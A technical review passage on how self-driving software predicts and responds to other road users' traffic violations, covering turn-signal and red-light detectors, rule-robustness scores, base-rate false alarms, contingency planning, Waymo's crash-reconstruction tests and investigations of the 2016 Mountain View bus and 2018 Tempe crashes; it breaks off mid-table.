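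Turn signals are hard to detect because they are small, they flash, and their shapes vary between car models. Sunlight reflecting off a red cover can look like a lit lamp. *Taillight Detection for Driving Intention Recognition in Multiscene Autonomous Driving* (Kong, Wenjuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that first adjusts the contrast of each image to suit the lighting. The detector remained accurate for vehicles up to 30 m away and relative speeds up to 25 km/h. Those limits suit city traffic and queues, but a car closing at 40 km/h on a motorway is outside them, and its driver's intentions matter more.

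Chai, Mu and Xu (2024) published the most detailed results, in *TLD*. They collected nearly 18 hours of driving video from around the world and labelled vehicle lights in about 153,000 images. Their software finds each vehicle, follows it from image to image, and passes cropped pictures of it to separate classifiers for brake lights and turn signals. A final step treats a signal as on after 0.1 seconds of light but as off only after 0.6 seconds of darkness, because a lamp that flashes once a second is dark for half a second at a time.

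The best turn-signal classifier that Chai and colleagues tested was right 98.6 percent of the time but found only about 82 percent of left and right signals. Its accuracy could be high despite the missed signals because most cars aren't signalling. Another network they tested labelled every vehicle "off" and still scored 95.1 percent. The results may also overstate how well the classifier works on new cars, because the team divided the images between training and testing at random, so pictures of the same car half a second apart could have ended up in both sets.

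*DeepSignals* (Frossard, Kee and Urtasun, 2019) describes an earlier detector from Uber's self-driving unit and the University of Toronto. The researchers labelled 1.26 million video frames, most of them of vehicles within 30 m. When people marked each vehicle's position by hand, the network was right on 70.9 percent of test frames and missed 24 percent of active signals. When software located the vehicles, as it must in a moving car, accuracy fell to 66.9 percent and the network missed 26 percent.

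*Vehicle Turn-Signal Detection for Automated Flagging Systems* reports 78.6 percent accuracy in detecting turn signals with a camera on a device that directs traffic. The camera is stationary, which makes the task easier in one respect, but it has to detect signals from the front lights of approaching vehicles.

If drivers signal for 51 percent of lane changes, as in the American count, and software detects 82 percent of those signals, the ego vehicle gets a turn-signal warning for about 42 percent of lane changes. For the rest, it has to rely on the other vehicle's motion.

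### Scoring a rule by its margin

Whether a driver is close to breaking a rule depends on how measurements of speed, drift and distance combine. Gressenbuch and Althoff handled this with robustness, the margin by which a formal rule is satisfied or broken. For a speed limit, robustness is the limit minus the car's speed, and for the safe-distance rule, it is essentially the actual gap minus the required gap.

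Suppose the rule requires a gap of 13 m, and a driver's gap shrinks from 18 m to 15 m within a second. A yes-or-no check shows both times that she is keeping the rule, but her robustness falls from +5 m to +2 m. If the trend continues, she will break the rule in less than a second.

For a longer formula, the software takes the lowest score among parts joined by "and", and the highest among parts joined by "or". "Not" reverses the sign. Because this compares quantities in different units, such as distances and angles, Gressenbuch and Althoff first divided each one by a realistic range, such as 200 m for distances along the road and 20 m for sideways distances, to put every score between −1 and 1. For the safe-distance rule, the software scored the driver against every other vehicle and kept the lowest result, so the network always received the same number of inputs regardless of traffic.

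Researchers trained neural networks on three German motorway rules: keeping a safe distance, not braking hard without reason, and obeying the speed limit. The network used 1.6 seconds of recorded driving from the highD dataset to predict whether the driver would be breaking the rule at each 0.2-second step of the next 4 seconds.

The experiments compared two types of network. The first, a multi-layer perceptron, takes in the whole 1.6 seconds at once. The second, a recurrent network, reads the steps in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones. The inputs also varied. Networks that received only the positions and speeds of the driver and the most relevant other vehicle did worse on average, possibly because those inputs leave out information such as the local speed limit. The best combinations always included the robustness of the individual statements in the formula, such as "in the same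 lane".

Some violations were so rare that they made training difficult. Drivers braked hard without reason in only 0.02 percent of time steps, so a network could be right 99.98 percent of the time by never predicting it. Gressenbuch and Althoff therefore kept every violating example and discarded compliant ones at random until violations made up 40 percent of the training data. This changed the speeding data little, since speeding already took up 37 percent of time steps, but it removed nearly all the compliant examples for needless braking. They also gave more weight in training to examples the network predicted poorly.

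The baseline predicted each vehicle's path from 5 seconds of history, then checked the predicted paths against the formulas. Its path predictions were good, with an average error that grew from 1 cm at the first step to 76 cm at 4 seconds. Gressenbuch and Althoff compared the methods with a score that treats finding violations as twice as important as avoiding false alarms.

| Rule | Networks against the baseline | Effect of looking further ahead |
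|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | Equal | Hardly any |
| Safe distance | Networks better | Predictions get gradually worse |
| No needless hard braking | Networks better up to 2.4 s, baseline better after that | Networks fail beyond about 2 s |

Speeding is easy to foresee because motorway speeds change slowly, so there was little left for the networks to improve.

The safe-distance result probably reflects what each method learned to predict. The baseline learned to predict where cars would be on the road, and a small error in speed can change whether the rule is judged to be broken. With Maierhofer's braking figures, overestimating a following car's speed by 1 m/s at 120 km/h increases the required gap by 3.6 m, which is enough to turn a legal gap into a predicted violation. The networks learned to predict directly whether the rule would be broken, so their training penalised those mistakes.

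Needless braking is hard to predict, partly because there are few examples. More data may not solve the other problem, which is that the rule covers only braking without an apparent reason. Software can detect a slower car that a driver will brake for, but the recordings contain no advance sign that she will brake because she has dropped her phone or nearly missed her exit. The partial success in the first two seconds may come from drivers who had already begun to slow down.

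The experiment doesn't cover the red-light runners and pedestrians who worried Gressenbuch and Althoff most, because motorways have no traffic lights and normally no pedestrians. It is good evidence that software can predict common violations that build up gradually, but much weaker evidence about sudden ones.

### Classifying drivers at intersections

Research on intersections began with warning systems for human drivers. In an early study published by VTRC, Virginia's transportation research council, researchers recorded six stop-sign approaches for more than sixteen months in total. They wanted data good enough to build software that could judge whether an approaching driver was a threat.

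*Behavior Classification Algorithms at Intersections and Validation using Naturalistic Data* (2011), by Aoude, Desaraju and colleagues at MIT, compares two methods of classifying approaching drivers as compliant or violating. A support vector machine learns a boundary between the two classes from labelled examples, using measurements of each car's approach. A hidden Markov model treats the driver's intention as unobservable and estimates it from how the car moves from one moment to the next. The team tested both methods on traffic recorded in Christiansburg, Virginia, and published a further test, *Driver Behavior Classification at Intersections and Validation on Large Naturalistic Data Set*, in 2012.

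Sorting drivers into two classes made sense for a roadside warning, which only has to be on or off. A self-driving car's planner also needs the other car's expected arrival time.

Khoshkdahan, Laskov and Vinel (2026), in *Driver Behavior Estimation at Signalized Intersections Using a Physics-Constrained Decision-Conditioned Autoregressive Transformer*, predict both whether a driver will stop and the path the car will take. They had 30 people drive an Audi A6 along an empty road in Germany towards a portable traffic light, which switched to yellow when the car was between 12 and 79 m away. Most runs were at 40 to 60 km/h. Satellite positioning located the car to within centimetres. In 392 runs the drivers decided for themselves whether to stop, and in another 57 they were told to stop.

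The deceleration a driver needed to stop when the light turned yellow predicted whether they would stop better than any other single measure. Drivers who stopped had needed 2.0 m/s² on average. Between about 2 and 4 m/s², drivers hesitated, and some stopped while others drove on. This threshold varied with distance, since drivers accepted harder braking when they were farther from the light as it changed.

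A small network that received only the car's speed and required deceleration at that moment predicted the decision correctly in 92.4 percent of test runs. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested it on people whose driving it hadn't seen in training, accuracy fell to 87.9 percent, and almost a third of its "go" predictions were wrong. The second result is the relevant one for a self-driving car, which nearly always encounters drivers it hasn't seen before. That result is consistent with the finding from rural stop signs that the driver matters more than the intersection.

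A second network then predicted the car's braking step by step until it stopped or crossed the line. Its predicted distances were off by 0.62 m on average. When the researchers removed the first network's decision from the inputs, the error in acceleration grew by up to 2.6 times, likely because drivers tend to either stop or drive on, and hardly any take a path halfway between the two.

The software makes these predictions early, as soon as the light changes. A car travelling at 50 km/h that is 40 m away is then 2.9 seconds from the stop line. A system that waited until the car needed to brake at 4 m/s² to stop in time would give a warning only 1.7 seconds before the car reached the line.

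A driver who is predicted to go may still cross lawfully. In the runs at 50 km/h, yellow lasted 3 seconds, and a car covers 42 m in that time. A driver who kept her speed crossed on yellow if she was closer than 42 m when the yellow began, and entered on red if she was further away, although she could then have stopped by braking at 2.3 m/s² or less. Red-light runners in this setting are therefore drivers who keep going when stopping would have been fairly easy, at the lower edge of the range where drivers hesitate. To identify them, software has to combine the predicted decision with the arrival time and the length of the yellow. A self-driving car on the cross street often can't see the other driver's signal and would have to infer that signal's state from its own light.

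The participants were also alone on the road, knew that they were taking part in an experiment, and had instructions to follow normal traffic rules. None of them was drunk, looking at a phone or fleeing the police. The study shows how attentive drivers make a difficult choice, but it provides little evidence about drivers who haven't noticed the light, because they aren't making a decision that their speed could reveal.

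### Why most warnings would be false

When violations are rare, a detector that seldom misjudges a driver can still be wrong about most of the drivers it flags. Suppose 1 in 1,000 drivers approaching a red light runs it, and a detector catches 95 percent of those who do but also flags 2 percent of those who stop. Of 100,000 drivers, 100 run the light and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 who stop, so 95 of its 2,093 warnings are right, or about 4.5 percent.

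This is the base-rate problem. When an event is rare, even a small error rate among the many ordinary cases produces more false alarms than there are real events. The next table shows the results under different assumptions. Its last row uses the detection and false-alarm rates of Kılınç and colleagues' best model at 4 seconds, with an assumed 5 percent share of lane changes.

| Event | Share of drivers | Caught | False alarms among the rest | Warnings that are right |
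|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a red light | 0.1% | 95% | 2% | 4.5% |
| The same, with a tenth of the false alarms | 0.1% | 95% | 0.2% | 32% |
| Running a red light, among drivers who arrive as it changes | 1% | 95% | 2% | 32% |
| Changing lanes within 4 seconds | 5% | 93% | 1.7% | 74% |

The lane-change model and the red-light detector have similar error rates, but the lane-change warnings are far more useful because lane changes are common. The third row shows that accounting for when violations are likely can help the software as much as cutting its errors to a tenth. For example, a driver who reaches the line just after the light has changed is more likely to run it than one who arrives twenty seconds later.

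Waiting until a car is closer to the line also reduces false alarms. Many drivers going 10 m/s at 20 m from the line are about to brake, but almost none still going that fast at 8 m will stop.

Warnings from a detector can be worth acting on even if only 4.5 percent of them are correct, since that is 450 times the one-in-10,000 threshold in the earlier braking example. The relevant p is lower because not every red-light runner would hit the ego vehicle, but it is probably still above the threshold. However, if a fleet met those 100,000 drivers in a day and braked hard at every warning, it would make about 2,000 needless hard stops, each risking a rear-end collision if someone was following too closely. Whether a planner should brake hard or ease off depends on how reliable the estimated probability is.

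The probability itself therefore matters, as well as the ranking of drivers from safe to suspicious. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 20 percent chance happen 20 percent of the time. Kılınç and colleagues found that their best model's predicted chance of a lane change differed from the observed frequency by 5.6 percentage points on average. Adjusting the outputs against a separate set of recordings reduced the difference to 2.2 points without making the model less accurate.

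Training on an artificial mix of examples harms calibration much more. Gressenbuch and Althoff trained a network on data in which 40 percent of examples were violations. If such a network gives a driver a 50 percent chance of needless braking, the same evidence implies a chance of about 0.03 percent on the road, where such braking takes up only 0.02 percent of time steps. Gressenbuch and Althoff chose their alarm thresholds on separate data, which is enough to decide when to raise an alarm. But a planner that multiplies p by the harm of a crash would first have to adjust the network's output to the real rate.

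### Whether learned motion models reproduce violations

The predictors described so far each predict one kind of event. Large learned motion models instead train on many hours of recorded traffic and generate several possible futures for everyone in a scene. In principle, one of those futures could include a driver running a red light, even if the model wasn't designed to predict that violation.

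Violations are hard to learn to predict because few clips in the training data contain a gross violation, and some of the apparent ones are data errors. *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (2025) corrects missing and wrong traffic-light states in one of the most widely used datasets. It measures the share of 9-second clips with traffic lights in which any vehicle crosses the stop line on red. Because red-light running is rare, the paper uses a low rate as a sign that its corrected light states are accurate.

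The rate falls if a vehicle counts as running the light only when it crosses at least 3 seconds after the light turned red. Some of that drop must come from drivers who crossed just after the change, and some could come from light changes recorded a second or two early. The rate also overstates how often individual drivers run a light, because it is measured per clip. A clip with ten vehicles counts even if only one of them runs the light.

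Another way to test a model is to count the violations in its output. *Evaluating Generative Vehicle Trajectory Models for Traffic Intersection Dynamics* (2025) had a model drive every vehicle at a simulated intersection for a little over an hour, 1,026 vehicles in all, and counted red-light violations, near-collisions, and cars that stopped in the middle of the intersection or too far before the line. A model can make such mistakes even when its average error in predicting paths is small, because a car that it predicts will stop 2 m past the line is only 2 m from the correct position.

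The training data for this test came from SUMO, a traffic simulator whose drivers normally obey the lights, so a red-light violation by the model was a mistake. A model trained on real recordings should produce some violations, because human drivers sometimes run red lights.

Waymo's Sim Agents benchmark scores traffic simulators on how realistically they reproduce human driving, including violations. A model generates 32 versions of each recorded scene and is scored on how probable those versions make the recorded behaviour. The measures include collisions, leaving the road and, in newer editions, traffic-light violations. A model whose simulated drivers run red lights too often loses points because most recorded drivers stopped.

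The opposite mistake, simulating drivers who never run red lights, barely lowers a model's score. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a perfectly realistic model would show a given driver running the light in at least one of the 32 versions only about 3 percent of the time. A model that makes this mistake would look almost identical, and would lose points only on the very few scenes where a recorded driver ran the light. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict gross violations. To test how a car handles them, developers have to add them to the simulation deliberately.

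## Simulated tests of how a car should respond

Even with a well-calibrated forecast, the planner must decide how to respond. Suppose a self-driving car is traveling at 15 m/s (34 mph) on a road with priority, 33 m from a side road. Another car is approaching the stop sign there at 8 m/s (18 mph). It is 16 m from the stop line, which is 3 m short of the self-driving car's path, and there is a 2 percent chance that its driver won't stop.

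In this example, the self-driving car takes half a second to react and can brake at 8 m/s². The other driver could still stop by braking gently, at 2 m/s², so her speed is weak evidence of whether she will. If she hasn't slowed a second later, she will have to brake at 4 m/s² to stop, and the self-driving car will have a reason to react. Its planner has to choose what to do in the meantime.

### Three plans for a 2 percent chance

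| Plan for the first 1.5 seconds | If she stops | If she doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Keep driving at 15 m/s | No time lost | Ego vehicle brakes too late and hits her car at 27 km/h |
| Ease off at 1.5 m/s² | 0.2 s lost | Ego vehicle brakes hard and stops 2 m short |
| Brake at 3.4 m/s², enough to stop before her path | 0.8 s lost | Ego vehicle stops well short |

The time lost includes getting back up to speed at 1.5 m/s².

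One way to choose is to weigh each outcome by its probability. As with hard braking, easing off is worthwhile if p × C exceeds B, but B is now only a fifth of a second and a barely noticeable change of speed. If p is 2 percent, a crash has to be only about 50 times as bad as that small delay and change of speed to justify easing off. A car that eases off for 50 such drivers loses about 11 seconds in total, and on average one of the 50 doesn't stop.

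This method depends on an accurate forecast. If the planner weights the crash as heavily as an hour's delay, slowing down is the better choice whenever p is above about 1 in 16,000. A model trained on recordings with almost no such drivers could estimate p below that threshold, and the planner would then not slow the car.

A planner can instead ignore the probabilities and guard against the worst outcome. If it must commit to a single path, it has to choose the third plan for every car that approaches a side road, however unlikely a violation is. The third plan's braking is also risky, because a driver following half a second behind, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, would end up about a metre from the ego vehicle's bumper. If the planner considers only lawful behaviour, as set-based prediction does by default, it assumes that the other driver will stop and chooses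 the first plan.

### Keeping a fallback open

Easing off protects the ego vehicle as long as the planner can still choose between two continuations afterwards. Engineers call this contingency planning. *CoPlanner* (2025) defines it with a branching time. Before that time, the ego vehicle follows the same path whatever the others do. After it, the plan has a separate continuation for each predicted future. The cost of a plan is

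J = J_shared + R(J₁, …, J_N)

where J_shared is the cost of the common part, J₁ to J_N are the costs of the branches, and R is the function that combines them. If R is a probability-weighted average, an unlikely crash counts for little, and if R is the maximum, the worst branch decides.

In the example, the plan branches after 1.5 seconds. The car eases off during the shared part, then either speeds up again or brakes at 8 m/s². If it kept a speed of 15 m/s during the shared part instead, the braking branch would end in a crash. The planner can also work out the least deceleration in the shared part that keeps the braking branch safe, which here is 1 m/s².

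Several planners use this idea, including LookOut (2021). *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) applies it with model predictive control, in which the car keeps recomputing its plan as new measurements arrive.

The evidence may still be unclear at the branching time. Suppose 5 percent of the drivers who stop haven't slowed after one second. If this driver hasn't slowed by then, the chance that she won't stop rises from 2 percent to 29 percent. The car should still brake hard, although about seven in ten of these hard stops will be needless.

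### Fatal crashes with Waymo's software at the wheel

In 2021, Waymo tested its software on reconstructions of real fatal crashes. The software took the place of the driver who caused the conflict and also the driver who had to respond. Waymo (2021) explained that it tested the responding role because human drivers will go on speeding through red lights and failing to yield. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared the results with a model of an attentive human driver. All four authors worked at Waymo, which first released the study in 2022.

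The researchers started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing that the work was for Waymo. The researchers left out crashes involving vehicles such as heavy trucks, and crashes on roads with limits above 45 mph. In each remaining crash, they replaced a driver with the simulated Waymo car, which approached at its own normal speed. They adjusted the timing so that the simulated car still met the other vehicle.

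In the study, the initiator is the road user whose surprising action began the conflict, and the responder is the other road user. The software avoided the crash in all 52 simulations in which it replaced the initiator, because it didn't repeat the action that had started the conflict. The table shows the 39 simulations in which it replaced the responder.

| Outcome as responder | Simulations |
|---|---|
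| Avoided the crash without an emergency manoeuvre | 20 |
| Avoided the crash by braking hard or swerving | 12 |
| Crashed despite braking hard or swerving | 4 |
| Another vehicle hit it from behind | 3 |

The 20 crashes avoided without an emergency show how much a car can gain by acting early. Some of the benefit came from keeping to the speed limit and leaving enough room, so the number doesn't measure how well the software predicts violations.

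Scanlon and colleagues then ran their human model, called NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict), on the 16 simulations that needed an emergency manoeuvre. NIEON took over from Waymo's software when the conflict arose, so it benefited from any slowing the software had already done. NIEON prevented 10 of the 16 crashes, and Waymo's software prevented 12. NIEON cut the estimated risk of serious injury by 84 percent, and the software cut it by 93 percent.

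Drivers turning left across the responder's path caused all six crashes that NIEON failed to prevent. In three of them, NIEON hadn't begun to brake or swerve before impact. Scanlon and colleagues attribute the software's advantage mainly to its earlier response.

A difference of two crashes is weak evidence. If two equally good drivers had different outcomes in only two crashes, there would be a 50% chance that the same driver did better in both. The injury estimates are more convincing because the software had the lower risk in all six crashes that NIEON failed to prevent.

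The simulations can only estimate whether a Waymo car would have avoided each crash. The simulated car that started the conflict follows its reconstructed path whatever the Waymo car does, but a real driver might have braked, or swerved the same way as the Waymo car. The reconstructions also leave out most of the surrounding traffic, so a swerve that succeeded in simulation might have hit a third car.

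The test doesn't measure false alarms either, because a crash happened in every case. In the side-road example, it would include only the 2 percent of drivers who don't stop. Software that braked hard for everyone would do well on the test, but it would be unbearable in traffic because it would also brake for the drivers who do stop. A full assessment also needs the crash rates of real fleets, which reflect any new conflicts the software creates.

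### How NIEON times its response

People respond faster when a threat develops quickly. A human model with a fixed reaction time is simpler but misses this effect. The UN's reference driver for lane-keeping systems, for example, always takes 1.15 seconds to start braking. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, the study behind NIEON, instead treats a response as a change of belief. A driver expects another car to yield, sees evidence that it won't, and acts once enough evidence has built up.

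To measure this in recorded driving, people watched the video and marked two moments. The first is when a driver could first see something that contradicted her expectation, such as unexpected brake lights ahead. The second is when the evidence became conclusive. The time between them is the ramp-up time, and the model's response time, counted from the first moment, is

response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time

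The model responds after 0.63 seconds if a threat becomes obvious at once, and after 1.57 seconds if the threat takes two seconds to become obvious. The UN's fixed response time of 1.15 seconds corresponds to a threat that takes about 1.1 seconds to become obvious.

Suppose a driver on the side road is travelling at 8 m/s. The first sign of a violation comes when she would need to brake at 3 m/s² to stop, and the evidence is conclusive when she would need 6 m/s². Those moments are 0.67 seconds apart, so the formula gives a response time of 0.94 seconds. The ego vehicle, with its fixed threshold of 4 m/s², would brake about a tenth of a second before NIEON. This calculation is only illustrative, because the formula comes from rear-end conflicts and Waymo fitted separate models to other kinds of conflict.

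The formula is based on 36 crashes and near-crashes from a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. The researchers excluded drivers who were drowsy, impaired or looking away. They checked the formula against four driving-simulator experiments. It accounted for 62 percent of the variation in average response times, but predicted faster responses than the participants gave in three of the four. In one experiment the participants took 3.16 seconds on average, and the formula predicted 2.36. If anything, these faster predictions make NIEON a harder standard to beat in slowly developing conflicts.

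Waymo also decides how strict the standard is. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that the company judges its software against NIEON and can adjust the pass mark by changing the constant in the response-time model. Raising the constant from 0.63 to 0.83 seconds, for example, would let the model driver travel another 3 m at 15 m/s before responding. Waymo says it bases the setting on a minimum level of acceptable risk.

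### What happens when the model driver trusts others

NIEON simulates a driver only once a conflict has begun, while ReD (Reference Driver), a newer model that Waymo built with TU Delft, also simulates the driving beforehand. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) tests ReD in a scenario where another driver fails to yield, which is close to the side-road example.

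The human data came from a driving simulator in Guelph, Canada. Participants approached a green light while another car turned right on red into their lane. In one version, the other car had been waiting at the line and pulled out when the participant was about four seconds away. In the other, it approached at a steady speed without stopping and was due to cross the line when the participant was about 1.5 seconds from the intersection. The researchers used 26 people's first encounters in each version and ran the model 96 times on each.

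The participants and the model both avoided most crashes with the car that had been waiting but often hit the car that never stopped. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the participants', although the researchers hadn't tuned it on this scenario.

Schumann and colleagues then removed parts of the model one at a time. By default, the model assumes that other drivers will follow the rules until they visibly break them. Without this assumption, it reacted sooner at the intersection and avoided nearly every crash. But it became unrealistically cautious in ordinary traffic, because it planned for every movement other drivers could physically make. Assuming that others will follow the rules lets people drive normally, but it also delays their response to a violator.

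Reacting sooner doesn't always help. In another test, an oncoming car drifted partly into the model's lane, and most human participants steered towards the shoulder. One version of the model reacted without waiting for evidence to build up, and it braked to a stop. A stationary car can't move sideways, so the oncoming car usually hit it. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) also found that drivers in head-on conflicts wait between noticing the threat and responding, so a single reaction time doesn't describe them well.

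These results make ReD a more realistic model of a person but harder to use as a standard, because a self-driving car that only matched it would often hit the driver who never stopped. Waymo says ReD runs without human annotation and could therefore assess thousands of scenarios. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), the preprint of the study, discloses that Waymo employed four of the authors and funded part of the work at Delft.

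### Whose violations one planner predicts

Planners usually look only a few seconds ahead, so they can end up where a violation is unavoidable. In *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025) trained a planner to avoid this. Accounts of their work differ on whose violations the planner predicts. The survey by Manas and colleagues describes it as a way to avoid "someone else's future violation", while the paper's abstract refers only to "potential traffic rule violations".

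In the paper's formulas, all three rules apply to the ego vehicle. It must keep a safe distance, must not drive faster than traffic in the lanes to its left, and must stay in the rightmost lane at a no-overtaking sign. The planner therefore predicts the ego vehicle's own violations.

A car overtaking a long truck may comply with every rule for the next two seconds, which is as far ahead as this planner looks. But if a no-overtaking sign is coming up, the car may not have room to get back into the right lane in time. Huang and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate, for each position the car could reach, how well it would comply with the rules from then on, using robustness as the reward. The planner then favors paths that lead to positions with high estimates.

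The tests used 100 scenes from the highD motorway recordings, with signs added by hand because the originals had none. With a sign at 300 m, the planner began to favour the right lane about 70 m before it, while a version without the network did so 50 m before. Part of this difference may come from detection range, since the network received the distance to a sign from up to 100 m away and the other version detected it at 50 m. The paper reports training curves and maps of the network's estimates, but no count of violations avoided.

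Other drivers do affect the safe-distance rule. The network rated a wider area behind other cars as risky, apparently to allow for sudden braking and lane changes. This caution is useful, but most of the behaviour it guards against is legal.

### Making simulated drivers break the rules

*A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles* (2026) describes how developers of simulated drivers moved from fixed rules for following other cars and changing lanes to models that learn from recorded traffic. These recordings seldom contain crashes, so *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) uses crash data to create risky situations.

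Some training methods remove violations. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) checks simulated drivers at every time step and marks red-light running and wrong-way driving as invalid behaviour. This makes ordinary traffic more believable, but it also removes the rule-breaking drivers that a defensive planner needs to encounter. According to *TrafficSignBench* (2026), most simulators have no explicit traffic rules, and testers often design scenarios by hand.

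Other researchers build generators that turn one driver in a recorded scene into an opponent who causes a conflict. *CrashDojo* (2026) bases its opponents on real accidents. In 100 scenes from the nuPlan dataset, the opponent and the self-driving car collided in 34.5 percent of runs with planners that had learned from data, and in 9.7 percent of runs with rule-based ones. An older generator, SAFE-SIM, produced identical rates, but its opponents hit other cars more often, in 20 percent of runs with the learned planners compared with 10.5 percent for *CrashDojo*. Opponents that hit other cars are less believable as violators, which makes SAFE-SIM's collision rates less informative.

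The planners' assumptions explain some of these crashes. *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (2025) tested three rule-based planners. One treated the opponent as a car to follow and braked early, so it crashed less. Another, PDM, assumed that every other vehicle would keep its current velocity, and crashed more. At the side road, PDM would correctly predict that a driver who doesn't stop will keep going, but it would wrongly predict the same of a driver about to brake. Its assumption fails when another driver suddenly changes speed or direction.

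Collision rates also depend on how researchers set up the scenario generator, so a company's choice of settings affects any single rate it reports, whether or not the company intends it. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) tested planners in scenarios where the car ahead brakes, using only crashes that the self-driving car could have avoided. On the same 64 cases, changing one constant in the generator raised the failure rate of a learned planner called Flow Planner from 13 to 42 percent. Another learned planner's rate rose only from 8 to 11 percent.

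*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) creates dangerous scenes that target the weaknesses of a particular planner. Training on these scenes cut the SparseDrive planner's crash rate in simulated emergencies from 28.0 to 12.2 percent, and the DiffusionDrive planner's from 37.5 to 19.2 percent. SparseDrive's collision rate in normal driving didn't change.

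Scenes with fixed scripts helped much less with DiffusionDrive, which still crashed in 34.3 percent of runs. Developers who script only the violations they think of may miss the ones a planner handles worst. The gains were also measured in simulation, where software generates the violators.

### Drivers who can't react

The simplest simulations replay recorded traffic, so the other drivers follow their original paths even if the ego vehicle does something different. *AETHER* (2026) measured the effect of this in 656 pairs of runs, testing four learned planners in the same scenes with replayed drivers and with simulated drivers who could react. With reacting drivers, there were about 28 fewer collisions per 100 runs that weren't the ego vehicle's fault and about 4 more that were, though that increase could be chance.

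Of the 200 collisions in replay that weren't the ego vehicle's fault, 98 percent were rear-end collisions. The ego vehicle had braked harder than 4 m/s² shortly before only 6 percent of them. The collisions probably happened because a replayed driver can't slow down when the ego vehicle is slower than the car in the recording. At the side road, a replayed driver close behind could run into a car that had sensibly eased off, and the cautious plan would do worse in the test.

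Replay can also give high scores to planners that ignore other road users. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (2026) examined NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths against recorded scenes. It argues that defensive driving requires anticipating hidden hazards and keeping a margin, as well as avoiding recorded collisions. It treats a win by a "blind" planner as an important warning sign about the test.

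Simulated drivers who react solve only part of the problem, because most of them learned from recordings of normal driving. Those recordings contain few examples of what drivers do just after missing a stop sign. Such a driver may brake when she sees the ego vehicle, freeze, or accelerate to get out of the way. In the side-road example, the ego vehicle stops 2 m short of her path. If she brakes and stops across the road, the ego vehicle still avoids a crash, but if she swerves towards it, 2 m may not be enough.

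## Investigations of crashes where software misjudged other road users

Simulated drivers react only as their designers or training data allow. Crash investigations record what real people did after a self-driving car misjudged them, and often what the car's software had predicted. In three of the best-documented crashes, the sensors detected the other road user, but the software wrongly predicted what that person would do. The crashes in Tempe and San Francisco involved a rule violation, while in Mountain View the software predicted a courtesy that the other road user didn't extend.

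### A bus in Mountain View, February 2016

On 14 February 2016, a Google test car hit the side of a public bus on El Camino Real in Mountain View, California. The car was in the far right lane and had signalled a right turn on red onto Castro Street, according to Google's report to the state, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *It had to happen eventually* (2016). The lane is wide enough for two lines of traffic, so the car had moved towards the kerb to let others pass on its left. Google had programmed its cars to do this only a few weeks earlier, because a turning car in the middle of the lane annoys the drivers behind it.

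A Google self-driving car in California stopped because sandbags around a storm drain blocked its way. When the light turned green, traffic moved past it and a bus approached from behind, according to Google's monthly testing report, which is quoted in Dezeen's *Google's self-driving vehicle crashes with bus in California* (2016). Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), where the report is now published, says the car let some vehicles pass, then angled back towards the middle of the lane at about 2 mph and touched the side of the bus, which was doing 15 mph. The software had detected the bus but predicted that it would yield because the car was ahead of it.

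Pritchard (2016), in *Google self-driving car strikes bus on California street*, reported that nobody was hurt in the crash, which appeared to be the first that one of Google's cars had caused in testing. Google accepted some responsibility and didn't accuse the bus driver of breaking any rule.

The bus driver may not have had time to yield. At 15 mph, a bus travels 6.7 m each second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 3 m/s², which is already rough on standing passengers, needs about 17 m to stop. A car moving at 2 mph covers less than a metre in its first second, so the bus driver would have seen little movement to react to until the bus was almost alongside.

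Google's engineers replayed the incident and thousands of variations of it in simulation, then changed the software to expect buses and other large vehicles to yield less often than cars do. That corrects the software's estimate of how often buses yield, but a bus's own motion is better evidence of whether it will. For example, a bus still doing 15 mph when it is 10 m behind the self-driving car hasn't begun to yield.

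The test driver had watched the bus in the mirror and also expected it to slow or stop. Companies put test drivers in cars to catch the software's mistakes, but a driver who shares a mistaken expectation can't catch it.

### A pedestrian in Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself with an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the woman's crossing violated Arizona law and that drugs may have impaired her judgment.

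The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 m away. To forecast an object's movement, Uber's software first labelled it as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other", then assigned it a goal, if any, based on that label. It usually gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It gave an object labelled "other" no goal and treated it as standing still. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk got no explicit goal either.

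The software combined the goal with the object's tracking history, meaning the positions where the sensors had already detected it. But it discarded this history whenever the label changed. The table follows the NTSB's timeline, but the last column gives the required deceleration, calculated from the recorded speeds with the woman's position in place of the stop line.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Braking needed to stop in time |
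|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | 1.8 m/s² |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | 2.0 m/s² |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | 2.5 m/s² |
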